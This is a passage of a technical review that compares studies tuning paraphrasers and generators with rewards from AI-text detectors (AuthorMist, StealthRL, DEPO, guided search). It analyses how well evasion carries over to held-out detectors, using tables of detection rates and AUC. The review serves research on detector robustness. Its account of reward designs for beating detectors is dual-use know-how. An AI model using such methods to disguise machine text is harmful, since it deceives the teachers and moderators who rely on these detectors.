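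DEPO also gives each rewrite a separate advantage for similarity, multiplies it by $\lambda$, and adds it to the first advantage. Suppose the four similarities are 0.95, 0.85, 0.85 and 0.75. Rewrite 4 then has a similarity advantage of −1.41. With $\lambda = 0.5$ its combined advantage is still +0.59, but with $\lambda = 1$ it is −0.11, so the update makes that rewrite less likely. The similarity term changes how faithful the rewrites are, but the update still doesn't use B.

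It is possible to work out where this tuning would end up. For a reward with a drift penalty of strength $c$, a standard result gives the best policy as

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/c}.$$

The tuned policy gives more probability than the original model to rewrites with higher rewards. Suppose the four rewrites in the table are the only ones possible, the original model is equally likely to produce each, and $c = 0.5$. Tuning then changes their probabilities from 25% each to about 11%, 16%, 29% and 44%. The average score from A falls from 0.55 to 0.41, but the average from B rises from 0.55 to 0.62, so tuning against A has made the text easier for B to detect.

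Transfer is therefore a side effect of tuning against A. Tuning lowers the scores from B if the paraphraser's likely rewrites that score low on A also tend to score low on B. In the table, they tend to score high on B. Cheng and colleagues expect the scores to move together because they think good detectors all converge on a similar picture of human writing. That hypothesis may be true, but the objective does not reward low scores on B. There is also evidence that the convergence has limits. *Language Models Optimized to Fool Detectors* (2025) reports that detectors based on writing-style features remained effective against models tuned to evade detection.

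### Tuning against several detectors

A developer who wants to evade B as well can put it into the reward. Ranganath and Ramesh replace $p(y)$ with a weighted average of two detectors' scores,

$$\bar{p}(y) = w_1\,p_1(y) + w_2\,p_2(y), \qquad w_1 + w_2 = 1,$$

using OpenAI's larger RoBERTa detector and Fast-DetectGPT. They chose one supervised and one zero-shot detector so that the two would supply different signals.

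With equal weights on A and B, the average scores of the four invented rewrites are 0.75, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.45, and their advantages become −1.46, +1.10, −0.37 and +0.73. The update now favours rewrite 2 most and discourages rewrite 3, which training against A alone would have rewarded.

Because the reward averages the two detectors' scores, a policy can do well by concentrating on whichever detector is easier to evade. A rewrite that scores 0.90 on one and 0.10 on the other earns the same reward as one that scores 0.50 on each. Tuning uses both detectors, so only Binoculars and the MAGE classifier can be used to test transfer in StealthRL's evaluation.

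AuthorMist's reward formula averages over any number of detectors, which David and Gervais present as a way to avoid overfitting to one detector's weaknesses. In their experiments, though, they trained six separate policies, each against a single detector. Ranganath and Ramesh trained a policy against two detectors at once but left larger sets for future work, because every extra detector has to score every candidate rewrite during training. They don't know whether more detectors would improve evasion or make training unstable.

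## How much of the evasion carries over to other detectors?

Most of the evasion carries over to other detectors when measured by how often text gets past them at a 1% false positive rate, but much less does when measured by AUC, which reflects how reliably a detector ranks machine text above human text. Most of the evidence comes from two experiments on MAGE texts. In both, part of the fall in detection comes from rewording alone, not from tuning.

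### Four tuning detectors, eight test detectors

Cheng and colleagues sampled 2,000 machine texts and 2,000 human texts from MAGE, most of them between 100 and 500 tokens long. They paraphrased the machine texts with an 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 model, using the guided search that picks each token by its detector score. They ran the search once with each of four tuning detectors: the two sizes of OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, the MAGE classifier and RADAR. They then scored every set of paraphrases with all four and with two zero-shot detectors, Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR.

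Cheng and colleagues also tried two watermark detectors, KGW and Unigram. KGW picks a new list of favoured tokens at each position, based on the preceding tokens, while Unigram uses one list throughout. Because MAGE texts carry no watermark, they had a watermarked LLaMA-3.1 model continue the first 20 words of each machine text and used the continuations for these two detectors.

The table gives the TPR (%) at 1% FPR. Bold marks the results where the paraphraser was tested on the detector it was tuned against. The other 28 results for tuned paraphrasers measure transfer.

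| Test detector | Original | Plain paraphrase | Tuned on RoBERTa (large) | Tuned on RoBERTa (base) | Tuned on MAGE | Tuned on RADAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (large) | 16.3 | 9.6 | **0.0** | 0.6 | 1.1 | 1.3 |
| RoBERTa (base) | 18.2 | 11.9 | 0.0 | **0.0** | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| MAGE classifier | 76.8 | 61.6 | 14.2 | 29.1 | **4.5** | 20.1 |
| RADAR | 12.4 | 14.0 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 7.4 | **3.1** |
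| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.3 | 32.6 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| GLTR | 17.4 | 4.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| KGW watermark | 100.0 | 29.5 | 13.1 | 12.5 | 11.3 | 11.7 |
| Unigram watermark | 99.9 | 60.9 | 29.4 | 33.2 | 34.4 | 29.1 |
| Average relative fall | – | 30% | 88% | 81% | 85% | 87% |

All 28 transfer results are lower than both the original rate and the rate after a plain paraphrase.

The last row is Cheng and colleagues' summary. For each test detector, they divided the fall by the original rate, then averaged the eight ratios. The averages include the tuning detector, which should raise them, and the watermark detectors, which ran on different texts. Excluding these detectors changes the averages little. Each average then covers five held-out detectors, and the relative falls range from 78% to 92%.

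The plain-paraphrase figures are less reliable. The rates in the table imply an average fall of about 33%, slightly more than the reported 30%. Cheng and colleagues also say in their abstract that plain paraphrase raised the detection rate by 8.57% on RADAR and 15.03% on Fast-DetectGPT, but the table implies rises of 13% and 1%. It wouldn't be safe to conclude much from either rise anyway.

The 1% threshold depends on the 20 highest-scoring of the 2,000 human texts, and the rise on RADAR is 32 extra machine texts out of 2,000.

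### Relative and absolute falls

A relative fall is the share of a detector's original catches that an attack removes. An absolute fall is the drop in its detection rate, in percentage points. The relative fall can be much larger than the absolute fall if the detector caught few texts before the attack.

Cheng and colleagues highlight a 64% relative fall in RADAR's detection rate when the larger RoBERTa detector guides the search. The rate fell 8 points, from 12.4% to 4.4%, or 160 of the 2,000 texts. RADAR had already missed almost 88% of the machine texts before paraphrasing. On the MAGE classifier, the same paraphrases caused a relative fall of 82%, which sounds similar but amounts to 62.6 points, or 1,252 texts.

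RADAR's AUC barely changed, from 0.767 to 0.768. It distinguished the tuned paraphrases from human texts about as well as it had the originals, though fewer of them scored high enough to be flagged at a strict threshold. When the smaller RoBERTa detector or the MAGE classifier guided the search, RADAR's AUC rose to 0.826 and 0.807, respectively. Only tuning against RADAR itself lowered its AUC, to 0.723.

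AUC and detection rate can move in opposite directions under plain paraphrase too. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) ran the DIPPER paraphraser against nine detectors. AUC rose for five of them, yet all nine caught fewer machine texts at a fixed threshold. For Binoculars, AUC rose by 0.081 while the detection rate fell from 74% to 68%. The paper attributes this to DIPPER leaving its own signature and making the scores of machine texts more uniform. Fewer machine texts then score as low as human ones, which raises the AUC, but fewer also score extremely high, which lowers the detection rate at a strict threshold.

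### Splitting a fall into rewording and tuning

Write $T_0$, $T_p$ and $T_a$ for a detector's TPR on the original machine texts, the plain paraphrases and the tuned paraphrases. Then

$$T_0 - T_a = (T_0 - T_p) + (T_p - T_a).$$

The first bracket is the effect of rewording, and the second, on a held-out detector, is the transfer.

When the paraphraser is tuned against the larger RoBERTa detector, the MAGE classifier's score falls 62.6 points, from 76.8 to 14.2. Plain paraphrasing lowers the score by 15.2 points, to 61.6. Tuning accounts for the other 47.4 points, so about three quarters of the fall is transfer.

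Plain paraphrase leaves 80% of the original catches, and tuning leaves 23% of those. Multiplying the two gives 18%, a relative fall of 82%. Adding the two relative falls, 20% and 77%, would give 97%, which is too high because the second fall is measured from a smaller base.

Here is the same split for every detector held out from that search, in percentage points:

| Test detector | Total fall | From rewording | From tuning |
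|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (base) | 18.2 | 6.3 | 11.9 |
| MAGE classifier | 62.6 | 15.2 | 47.4 |
| RADAR | 8.0 | −1.6 | 9.6 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 32.0 | −0.3 | 32.3 |
| GLTR | 17.3 | 12.5 | 4.8 |
| KGW watermark | 86.9 | 70.5 | 16.4 |
| Unigram watermark | 70.5 | 39.0 | 31.5 |

The detection rates of Fast-DetectGPT and GLTR both fell by about 99% in relative terms, but for different reasons. Plain paraphrasing did not change Fast-DetectGPT's rate, so its whole fall is transfer from a supervised detector to a zero-shot one. This is probably the clearest case of transfer in the experiment. On GLTR, plain paraphrasing had already removed most of the detections, and tuning lowered the rate by less than 5 further percentage points.

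Subtracting the baseline can also make transfer look bigger. On RADAR, the baseline was a small rise, so the fall due to tuning (9.6 points) is larger than the total fall.

On the KGW watermark, rewording alone causes most of the drop in detection, as expected, since it replaces the tokens that carry the mark. But its share of the drop can vary for the same detector. Cheng and colleagues ran a second KGW test on text from LLaMA-2, where plain paraphrase left the detection rate at 54.9% and the tuned versions lowered it to between 4.5% and 13.2%, so tuning accounted for 42 to 50 points.

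The baseline should therefore come from the same experiment as the attack. For example, on original MAGE texts, Cheng and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.666 for Fast-DetectGPT, and Ranganath and Ramesh measured 0.661. After a plain paraphrase, the AUC rose to 0.873 in one study and fell to 0.588 in the other. The studies used different paraphrasers (a LLaMA model and a Qwen model) and may also have used different scoring models for the detector. Using one study's baseline with the other's attack would give a badly wrong estimate of the transfer.

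Tuned paraphrases might evade detectors because they stray further from the original, whatever the detector scores contribute. Cheng and colleagues partly address this by also paraphrasing the texts three times without any detector. The MAGE classifier still caught 58.5% of these, compared with 14.2% after one guided paraphrase. GPT-4o rated the triple paraphrases 4.26 out of 5 for keeping the meaning and the guided ones 4.48, so more rewording isn't enough to produce the effect.

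The experiments don't show whether the evasion depends on the detector's choices or whether any unusual choices would work. Because the search can pass over the paraphraser's likeliest token, it tends to choose less probable words than a plain paraphrase would. The perplexity figures are consistent with this. They average 9.28 for plain paraphrases and between 14.26 and 17.11 for guided ones, close to the 15.02 for human texts. Less probable words should lower the scores of zero-shot detectors no matter which detector guided the search. A control that picked among the same candidates at random would separate the two effects. Without it, the "from tuning" column may include some evasion that the tuning detector didn't cause.

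### Transfer compared with a direct attack

Another way to measure carry-over is to compare a transferred attack with one tuned on the test detector itself. The two RoBERTa detectors aren't much use for this, because they caught so few texts after a plain paraphrase that nearly any further attack brings their detection rate to zero. The MAGE classifier and RADAR still caught enough to make the comparison more useful. The table counts only the drop in detection beyond that caused by plain paraphrase.

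| Test detector and measure | Tuned on this detector | Tuned on another detector | Share carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE classifier, TPR at 1% FPR | 57.1 points | 32.5 to 47.4 points | 57% to 83% |
| MAGE classifier, AUC | 0.452 | 0.109 to 0.201 | 24% to 44% |
| RADAR, TPR at 1% FPR | 10.9 points | 6.0 to 9.6 points | 55% to 88% |
| RADAR, AUC | 0.158 | 0.055 to 0.113 | 35% to 72% |

Paraphrasers tuned on other detectors lower the MAGE classifier's detection rate more than half as much as one tuned on it directly, and in the best case more than four fifths as much. They lower its AUC less than half as much. Direct tuning brings the AUC down to 0.518, which is close to chance. Tuning on other detectors leaves it between 0.769 and 0.861, so the classifier still ranks a random machine text above a random human text about four times out of five.

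The right measure depends on how the detector is used. A university that accuses students only at a very low false positive rate would miss most of the AI text it would otherwise catch, whether the paraphraser was tuned against its detector or a different one. A moderation team that sends suspicious posts to human reviewers can accept more false positives, and at that looser threshold the transferred attack is far less damaging than the direct one.

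### StealthRL and its two held-out detectors

In the other experiment, Ranganath and Ramesh tested StealthRL, which they had tuned against both the larger RoBERTa detector and Fast-DetectGPT. They used 14,656 machine texts and 15,310 human texts from MAGE, enough to estimate a 1% false positive rate quite precisely.

They compared it with a plain paraphrase from the untuned base model, a method that writes four plain paraphrases and picks one by RoBERTa score, and a policy from AuthorMist. The figures are again TPR at 1% FPR, in per cent.

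| Test detector | Role for StealthRL | Original | Plain paraphrase | Picked from four by RoBERTa score | AuthorMist | StealthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (large) | Tuning | 20.3 | 11.1 | 5.8 | 5.6 | 0.2 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | Tuning | 38.8 | 14.8 | 9.2 | 6.7 | 0.2 |
| Binoculars | Held out | 36.7 | 15.8 | 5.1 | 3.6 | 0.2 |
| MAGE classifier | Held out | 84.3 | 72.0 | 66.6 | 65.1 | 8.9 |

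The fall on Binoculars is 36.5 points, with 20.9 from rewording and 15.6 from tuning. On the MAGE classifier, the strongest detector, it is 75.4 points, with 12.3 from rewording and 63.1 from tuning. The relative fall is larger on Binoculars (99% against 89%), but tuning accounts for four times as many points on the MAGE classifier, the largest transfer in either experiment.

The subtraction somewhat understates how well the tuning transfers to Binoculars. Plain paraphrase left Binoculars with a detection rate of 15.8%, so tuning could lower it by at most 15.8 points, and it lowered it by nearly that much. A small transfer figure can mean that the tuning didn't carry over or that the detection rate was already low. Reporting the rate after plain paraphrase next to the transfer figure helps readers tell which.

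An earlier evaluation of StealthRL, on 1,000 texts of each kind, shows how much the transfer estimate depends on the plain-paraphrase baseline. Binoculars detected 41.0% of the originals, 3.9% of the plain paraphrases and 0.1% of StealthRL's paraphrases. The total fall is a bit larger than in the full test, but the part due to tuning is only 3.8 points instead of 15.6. Comparing only the originals with StealthRL's paraphrases would hide this fourfold difference in estimated transfer, because the final detection rates in the two evaluations are almost the same, at 0.1% and 0.2%.

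AuthorMist is the single-detector baseline, and its evasion carried over poorly to the MAGE classifier. At a 1% false positive rate, Ranganath and Ramesh found that the classifier missed 34.9% of AuthorMist's paraphrases, compared with 28.0% of plain ones. Wang and colleagues independently got similar results, with 32.1% and 27.6% missed. AuthorMist's gain over plain paraphrasing was therefore roughly 5 to 7 percentage points.

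Ranganath and Ramesh describe the AuthorMist baseline as tuned on RoBERTa alone, but their list of models shows that they ran the version David and Gervais trained against Originality.ai, a commercial detector. None of the four test detectors, including RoBERTa, was therefore used to train it. AuthorMist also started from a different base model than the plain paraphraser, so the gap between the two isn't purely an effect of tuning.

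The comparison can't establish that tuning on two detectors transfers much better than tuning on one. StealthRL was trained on texts from MAGE, the corpus it was later tested on, while AuthorMist was trained on scientific abstracts. The two also differ in base model, reward and tuning detectors. The only method in the table that relied on RoBERTa alone picks from four paraphrases, which is too weak an attack to stand in for a tuned policy.

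### The cost in text quality

StealthRL's paraphrases aren't very good. Ranganath and Ramesh had GPT-5-nano rate the writing of 500 paraphrases from each method, and StealthRL averaged 2.51 out of 5, compared with 3.78 for plain paraphrase. On their scale, 2 means unnatural phrasing frequently distracts the reader, 3 means understandable but noticeably stiff, and 4 means mostly natural. StealthRL's average perplexity was 149, compared with 25 for plain paraphrase. It also often failed to preserve the meaning, as the previous section reported.

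Evasion can transfer between Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT because both flag text that is too predictable, and a policy can beat both by writing awkwardly. A student who wanted to hand in the result would notice the awkwardness, and the teacher might too.

Ranganath and Ramesh used a smaller evaluation to choose among versions of the policy, and its results suggest that better-written paraphrases evade detectors less well. One version had a judged quality of 4.10, and RoBERTa, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught an average of 5.0% of its paraphrases. In the full test, where the paraphrases were much worse, the same detectors caught 0.2%. The comparison is rough because the texts differed, and it is odd that policies with the same reward weights differed so much in quality. Still, 5% may be a fairer estimate than 0.2% of what these detectors would catch if the paraphrases had to read well.

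Degraded text can evade several detectors without any tuning. Ranganath and Ramesh also tested an attack that swaps some letters for look-alike characters and uses no detector feedback. RoBERTa flagged 0.1% of the altered texts, Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars flagged practically none, and the MAGE classifier flagged 13.6%. Near-zero detection rates across several different detectors are therefore not, on their own, good evidence that a policy learned something general about how detectors work.

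Cheng and colleagues' paraphrases seem to be better, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. GPT-4o gave the guided paraphrases average ratings between 4.45 and 4.54, compared with 4.75 for plain ones. Cheng and colleagues call this a quality rating, but they asked GPT-4o only whether the meaning was preserved, so a stilted paraphrase could score 5.

The judge also made mistakes. One original text mentions the sentencing of a convicted killer. The plain paraphrase changed this to an upcoming trial, and GPT-4o lowered its score to 3 for that. The guided paraphrase also changed it to a trial, but GPT-4o gave it a 4, with the explanation that it had kept the sentencing. A separate comparison did cover fluency, and plain paraphrases won less than half the time in most cases. The guided ones didn't necessarily win the rest, because the judge could also declare a tie.

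### "Universal" and "shared architectural vulnerabilities"

Cheng and colleagues call their attack universal, and their table supports this for the direction of the effect. In all 28 transfer results, both AUC and detection rate are lower than for the plain paraphrase. This pattern can't be pure chance, and it holds for supervised, zero-shot and watermark detectors.

The size of the effect varies much more. The MAGE classifier still caught 14% to 29% of the paraphrases tuned on other detectors, and the Unigram detector caught 29% to 34%. When the baseline is the original texts instead of the plain paraphrases, RADAR's AUC didn't fall in any of the three transfer tests.

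The word is also too broad for the experiment, which covered eight openly available detectors, one paraphraser, and machine texts that all came from MAGE or from continuations of its openings. *Attacking Only Half the Data* tested each of nine detectors against 11 attacks and found no single attack that harmed all nine. "Harmed" must refer to the AUC here, since DIPPER lowered the detection rate of every detector. "Broadly transferable", which Cheng and colleagues also use, describes their results better.

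Ranganath and Ramesh originally wrote that StealthRL revealed "shared architectural vulnerabilities". In the latest version of their paper, they instead describe "a broader robustness failure" and write, "we do not claim a universal mechanism". The more cautious wording is sensible because the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of architecture. The four detectors differ in their networks, their training texts and the quantities they compute, and a single policy tuned on two of them at once can't show which of these differences matters.

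The held-out detectors fail in different ways. After StealthRL's rewrite, the MAGE classifier has an AUC of 0.891, so it still ranks most machine texts above human ones and misses them only at the strict threshold. Binoculars has an AUC of 0.055, so it usually scores human texts as more machine-like than the rewritten ones.

Cheng and colleagues' results allow a more direct check of whether shared architecture makes evasion carry over, since their two RoBERTa detectors differ mainly in size. If it does, tuning against one should lower the other's AUC more than tuning against an unrelated detector would. Tuning against the larger one did lower the smaller one's AUC the most, to 0.323, compared with 0.435 with tuning against the MAGE classifier and 0.464 against RADAR. But tuning against the smaller one lowered the larger one's AUC only to 0.557, slightly less than tuning against the other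 two did (0.543 and 0.538).

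## How does the choice of tuning detector shape what a policy can evade?

A policy usually evades its own tuning detector best. How well it evades other detectors depends heavily on which detector it was tuned against. In one set of six policies that differed only in their tuning detector, held-out detectors missed 20% to 95% of the rewrites on average, depending on the policy. Some policies made text easier for another detector to catch.

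### Swapping MAGE for RADAR

Wang and colleagues tuned DEPO, their method with a minimum similarity requirement, once against the MAGE classifier and once against RADAR, then tested both policies on RAID texts. The MAGE classifier missed 86% of the MAGE-tuned policy's rewrites, and RADAR missed 65%. The MAGE classifier missed 19% of the RADAR-tuned policy's rewrites, and RADAR missed 95%.

These results are not directly comparable because the two policies rewrote different samples of RAID. RADAR missed 35% of the plain paraphrases in the MAGE-tuned policy's sample and 72% in the RADAR-tuned policy's. Tuning against MAGE raised RADAR's miss rate by 30 points over plain paraphrase and tuning against RADAR raised it by only 23, so at face value, tuning against RADAR was the less effective way to evade it.

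The explanation is a ceiling. RADAR caught only 28% of the plain paraphrases in the second sample, so no policy could gain more than 28 points there. A fairer measure is the share of the remaining catches that tuning removes. If $m_p$ is the miss rate on plain paraphrases and $m_a$ the miss rate on tuned ones, that share is

$$\frac{m_a - m_p}{1 - m_p}.$$

The table gives miss rates, followed by this share.

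| Test detector | Plain, sample 1 | MAGE-tuned | Share removed | Plain, sample 2 | RADAR-tuned | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE classifier | 0% | 86% | 86% | 1% | 19% | 18% |
| RADAR | 35% | 65% | 46% | 72% | 95% | 82% |
| RoBERTa (large) | 84% | 99% | 94% | 96% | 98% | 50% |
| Binoculars | 36% | 85% | 77% | 50% | 87% | 74% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 27% | 78% | 70% | 34% | 84% | 76% |

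Each policy is clearly better than the other at evading the detector it was tuned against. Differences between the samples can't explain the gap on the MAGE classifier, because that classifier caught nearly all the plain paraphrases in both. RoBERTa caught too few plain paraphrases in the second sample for its share to mean much. The policies did about equally well against the two zero-shot detectors, so the choice of MAGE or RADAR for tuning hardly mattered there.

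The AUC results show the same pattern. RADAR's AUC on plain paraphrases was nearly the same distance from 0.5 in both samples (0.39 and 0.37). The MAGE-tuned policy reduced that distance to 0.32, and the RADAR-tuned policy reduced it to 0.09. For the MAGE classifier, the distance started at 0.38 in both samples and fell to 0.11 with the MAGE-tuned policy and 0.27 with the RADAR-tuned policy.

The AUC figures are probably more reliable than the miss rates. Wang and colleagues tested different prompt wordings on 640 of their 1,600 MAGE texts. With the default prompt, RoBERTa missed 84% of the MAGE-tuned policy's rewrites in this subset, compared with 58% in the full set, and RADAR missed 57%, compared with 36%. The AUCs hardly changed. Wang and colleagues say the thresholds were the same, but a subset that large shouldn't shift a miss rate by more than 20 points, and a different threshold would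 explain the shift.

The RADAR-tuned policy's 19% evasion rate against the MAGE classifier also depends on a lenient threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, that classifier missed 2% of StealthRL's rewrites of MAGE texts, but at a 1% false positive rate it missed 79%. Its AUC was 0.96 on those rewrites and about 0.77 on the RADAR-tuned policy's rewrites of RAID texts, so at a strict threshold it would probably miss far more than 19% of the RADAR-tuned policy's rewrites.

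### Detector or corpus?

The two policies also rewrote different texts during tuning, one from MAGE and the other from RAID, so either the detector or the corpus could explain why they behave differently.

Wang and colleagues also had the MAGE-tuned and RADAR-tuned policies rewrite the same texts, 640 from MAGE and 640 from RAID. On both corpora, each policy lowered the AUC of the detector it was tuned against (the MAGE classifier or RADAR) more than the other policy did. They conclude that the tuning detector affects the attack more than the training dataset does.

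This test removes the problem of unequal samples. It also counts against the idea that each policy just does well on texts like those it was tuned on, since the pattern held on both corpora. But it compares only two policies, which differ in both detector and corpus. Separating the two factors would take a policy tuned against RADAR on MAGE texts and another tuned against the MAGE classifier on RAID texts. The comparison also gives only curves, without AUC values, so it doesn't show the size of either effect.

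The conclusion is probably still right. Each policy's reward came from one detector's scores, and if the corpus alone explained the results, it would have to favour the matching detector both times by coincidence. For MAGE it might not be a coincidence, because the classifier was trained on the same corpus as the policy.

### Six policies, one corpus

David and Gervais tuned their six AuthorMist policies from the same base model on the same scientific abstracts, changing only the detector. Four detectors are commercial services (GPTZero, Sapling, Originality.ai and Winston AI), and the other two are OpenAI's RoBERTa detector and an openly available classifier from HelloSimpleAI. Each policy rewrote 300 AI-written news summaries, and all six detectors scored the rewrites.

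The table gives the percentage of texts that each detector missed. Bold marks the detector used for tuning. "No feedback" is a version of the paraphraser trained on the same texts but without detector scores.

| Test detector | Original | No feedback | GPTZero-tuned | OpenAI-tuned | HelloSimpleAI-tuned | Sapling-tuned | Originality-tuned | Winston-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero | 4 | 82 | **92** | 2 | 10 | 41 | 84 | 86 |
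| OpenAI | 100 | 61 | 19 | **96** | 42 | 85 | 93 | 52 |
| HelloSimpleAI | 50 | 81 | 82 | 82 | **98** | 95 | 100 | 98 |
| Sapling | 2 | 58 | 99 | 2 | 23 | **98** | 100 | 97 |
| Originality.ai | 0 | 18 | 44 | 0 | 0 | 8 | **94** | 68 |
| Winston AI | 33 | 89 | 100 | 12 | 73 | 99 | 100 | **100** |
| Held-out average | – | – | 69 | 20 | 30 | 66 | 95 | 80 |

The two policies that transferred worst were tuned against the two weakest detectors. On the original texts, OpenAI's detector had an AUC of 0.62 and HelloSimpleAI's 0.59, while the other four scored 0.95 or above. OpenAI's detector already missed every original text. If it was similarly weak on the abstracts used for tuning, almost any rewrite earned a high reward and the policy had little to learn from.

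That explanation makes sense, but only six policies support it, and the results of the guided search by Cheng and colleagues don't fit it. Their larger RoBERTa detector performed poorly on the original texts, yet paraphrases guided by it evaded other detectors about as well as those guided by the much stronger MAGE classifier.

Tuning against Originality barely improved evasion of GPTZero. The tuned policy got 84% of its rewrites past GPTZero, while the paraphraser without detector scores (the "no feedback" column) got 82% past it. Tuning helped much more on Sapling, where the figures were 100% and 58%. The policies tuned against OpenAI's and HelloSimpleAI's detectors did worse than the paraphraser without feedback on almost every held-out detector.

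The paraphraser without feedback is a demanding baseline, because it presumably learned to turn AI-written abstracts back into their human originals. It got an average of 65% past the six detectors, compared with 40% for DIPPER, which never saw those abstracts.

The differences between policies are more reliable than the absolute numbers. Some of the supposedly held-out detectors may have helped select the output, but a selection step common to all six policies couldn't explain why one averages 20% and another 95%. The meaning of the "original" column is also unclear, because David and Gervais describe it in one place as unmodified AI text and in another as output from the untuned base model.

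A detector can miss most of a policy's rewrites and still separate them from human text better than chance. David and Gervais report that Originality.ai missed 94% of the rewrites from the policy tuned against it, but its AUC on them was 0.80. GPTZero's AUC on the same rewrites was 0.84.

### Are hard detectors better to tune against?

In 2024, Nicks and colleagues argued that the detectors hardest to evade are also the most useful to tune against, because they rely on features that any accurate detector would use. They tuned generators, not paraphrasers, but they also tested whether evading one detector carries over to others.

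Their argument relies on the median AUC across a panel of detectors. The generator tuned against plain log-probability lowered that detector's AUC from 0.69 to 0.32, but the panel's median was still 0.74. The generator tuned against the larger RoBERTa detector had much less effect on its own detector, but left the panel's median lower, at 0.65.

The median is a poor measure of transfer, though, because it includes the tuning detector and ignores each detector's starting AUC. Across the five held-out detectors, AUC fell by an average of 0.09 for the generator tuned against the log-probability detector and 0.08 for the one tuned against RoBERTa, so tuning against the easier detector transferred no worse.

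The commercial detectors don't support the argument much better. By median, Originality.ai was the best to tune against and Winston AI the worst. But by average change on held-out detectors, GPTZero was the best, with a fall of 0.12, compared with 0.07 for Originality.ai and 0.03 for Winston AI. Even this ranking is uncertain, because Nicks and colleagues report conflicting results for GPTZero. In the cross-detector table, tuning against GPTZero leaves its own AUC at 0.57, but another table gives AUCs of 0.16 or lower for generators tuned against it.

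Nicks and colleagues also found that evasion carries over best between detectors with similar mechanisms, and this finding holds up better. The table shows the change in AUC for some of their open detectors. DetectGPT and DetectLLM both slightly reword a text and measure how that changes its probability or the ranks of its words.

| Tuned against | RoBERTa (large) | RoBERTa (base) | Log-probability | DetectGPT | DetectLLM |
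|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (large) | −0.21 | −0.23 | −0.08 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| RoBERTa (base) | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.10 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| DetectGPT | +0.03 | +0.01 | −0.17 | −0.34 | −0.28 |
| DetectLLM | +0.05 | +0.04 | −0.11 | −0.26 | −0.21 |
| Log rank | −0.26 | −0.31 | −0.14 | 0.00 | +0.02 |

Tuning a generator against one of the two RoBERTa detectors also helps it evade the other, and the same is true of DetectGPT and DetectLLM. Tuning against a detector in one pair has little effect on the detectors in the other pair. Among the commercial services, Originality.ai's performance fell the most when the generator was tuned against the larger RoBERTa detector, from 0.99 to 0.69. Nicks and colleagues attribute this to Originality.ai using a similar network.

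Log rank uses only the rank of each word under a language model, yet tuning against it lowered the larger RoBERTa detector's AUC more than tuning against the RoBERTa detector itself did. The generator tuned against log rank had also moved further from the original model, so it may have evaded detection more because it had changed more.

A later experiment is a clearer counterexample to the claim about hard detectors. *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* (Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews, 2025) applied the same tuning method to three models that write Reddit comments. Tuning against Fast-DetectGPT lowered its average AUC from 0.65 to 0.35 and Binoculars' from 0.66 to 0.34. StyleDetect, which compares a text's style with 100 examples from the untuned generator, fell only from 0.97 to 0.96.

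Tuning against StyleDetect again lowered its AUC only to 0.96, while Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars stayed at 0.65 and 0.66. StyleDetect was the hardest detector to beat, and tuning against it gave no useful transfer because the generator learned hardly any evasion. A useful tuning detector apparently has to both recognise machine text and give scores that the policy can learn to lower.

StyleDetect did have the advantage of those 100 examples. Rivera Soto and colleagues checked this by giving the same examples to a detector that compares meaning instead of style. That detector had an AUC of only 0.67 before any tuning.

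A model can also become better at evading several detectors without being tuned against any of them. In *Stress-testing Machine Generated Text Detection* (2025), tuning models to change their writing style lowered detectors' average performance by 5 to 35 points, depending on the generator and the kind of text. Some of the apparent transfer from a particular detector may therefore come from a more general change in style.

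### The MAGE-tuned policy on four corpora

A policy tuned on one kind of text may also lose its effect on another. Wang and colleagues tested this by running the MAGE-tuned policy on MAGE, M4, RAID and a set of peer reviews. Each cell below gives the miss rate on plain paraphrases, then on the policy's rewrites.

| Test detector | MAGE texts | M4 texts | RAID texts | Peer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
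| MAGE classifier (tuning) | 3% → 73% | 6% → 70% | 0% → 86% | 7% → 94% |
| RADAR | 26% → 36% | 38% → 51% | 35% → 65% | 53% → 84% |
| Binoculars | 74% → 92% | 93% → 95% | 36% → 85% | 84% → 95% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 74% → 91% | 77% → 93% | 27% → 78% | 64% → 78% |
| RoBERTa (OpenAI, large) | 47% → 58% | 77% → 83% | 84% → 99% | – |
| RoBERTa (peer reviews) | – | – | – | 4% → 41% |

Evasion of the tuning detector carried over very well to new kinds of text. The policy gained at least 64 points over plain paraphrase on every corpus, and it gained more on RAID and the peer reviews than on the corpus it was tuned on. Its gains against held-out detectors varied much more, from 2 points for Binoculars on M4 to 51 for Fast-DetectGPT on RAID.

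Much of that variation comes from how well the detector worked beforehand. Binoculars was already failing on M4, so a 2-point gain there is almost no evidence of whether the policy's rewrites would evade a working version of it.

Wang and colleagues write that the policy reduced separability for all five detectors on RAID. But by their own measure, the distance of the AUC from 0.5, separability rose for OpenAI's RoBERTa detector, from 0.27 on the originals to 0.33 on the rewrites. The detector's miss rate also rose, from 30% to 99%. The most likely explanation is that the separation reversed, with the AUC falling from 0.77 to about 0.17.

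### A detector that kept the ranking

The peer reviews include human reviews from ICLR, a machine learning conference, and reviews that language models wrote for the same papers. Wang and colleagues trained a small RoBERTa classifier on the reviews from 2017 to 2019 and tested it on those from 2020 to 2022. At a threshold meant to flag 1% of human reviews, the classifier caught at least 99.8% of the reviews by GPT-4o, Gemini and Claude, while Binoculars caught between 45% and 86%.

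In the attack test, the classifier missed 3% of the AI-written reviews before rewriting, 4% after a plain paraphrase and 41% after the MAGE-tuned policy's rewrite. Its AUC still stayed near 0.99, because the policy lowered many reviews' scores below the detection threshold but few below the scores of human-written reviews.

An AUC this high limits how many texts a detector can miss at other thresholds. Let $m(f)$ be the miss rate when the threshold flags a share $f$ of human texts. A stricter threshold can't miss fewer machine texts, so the miss rate is at least $m(f)$ at every false positive rate below $f$. The average miss rate over all false positive rates equals one minus the AUC, which gives

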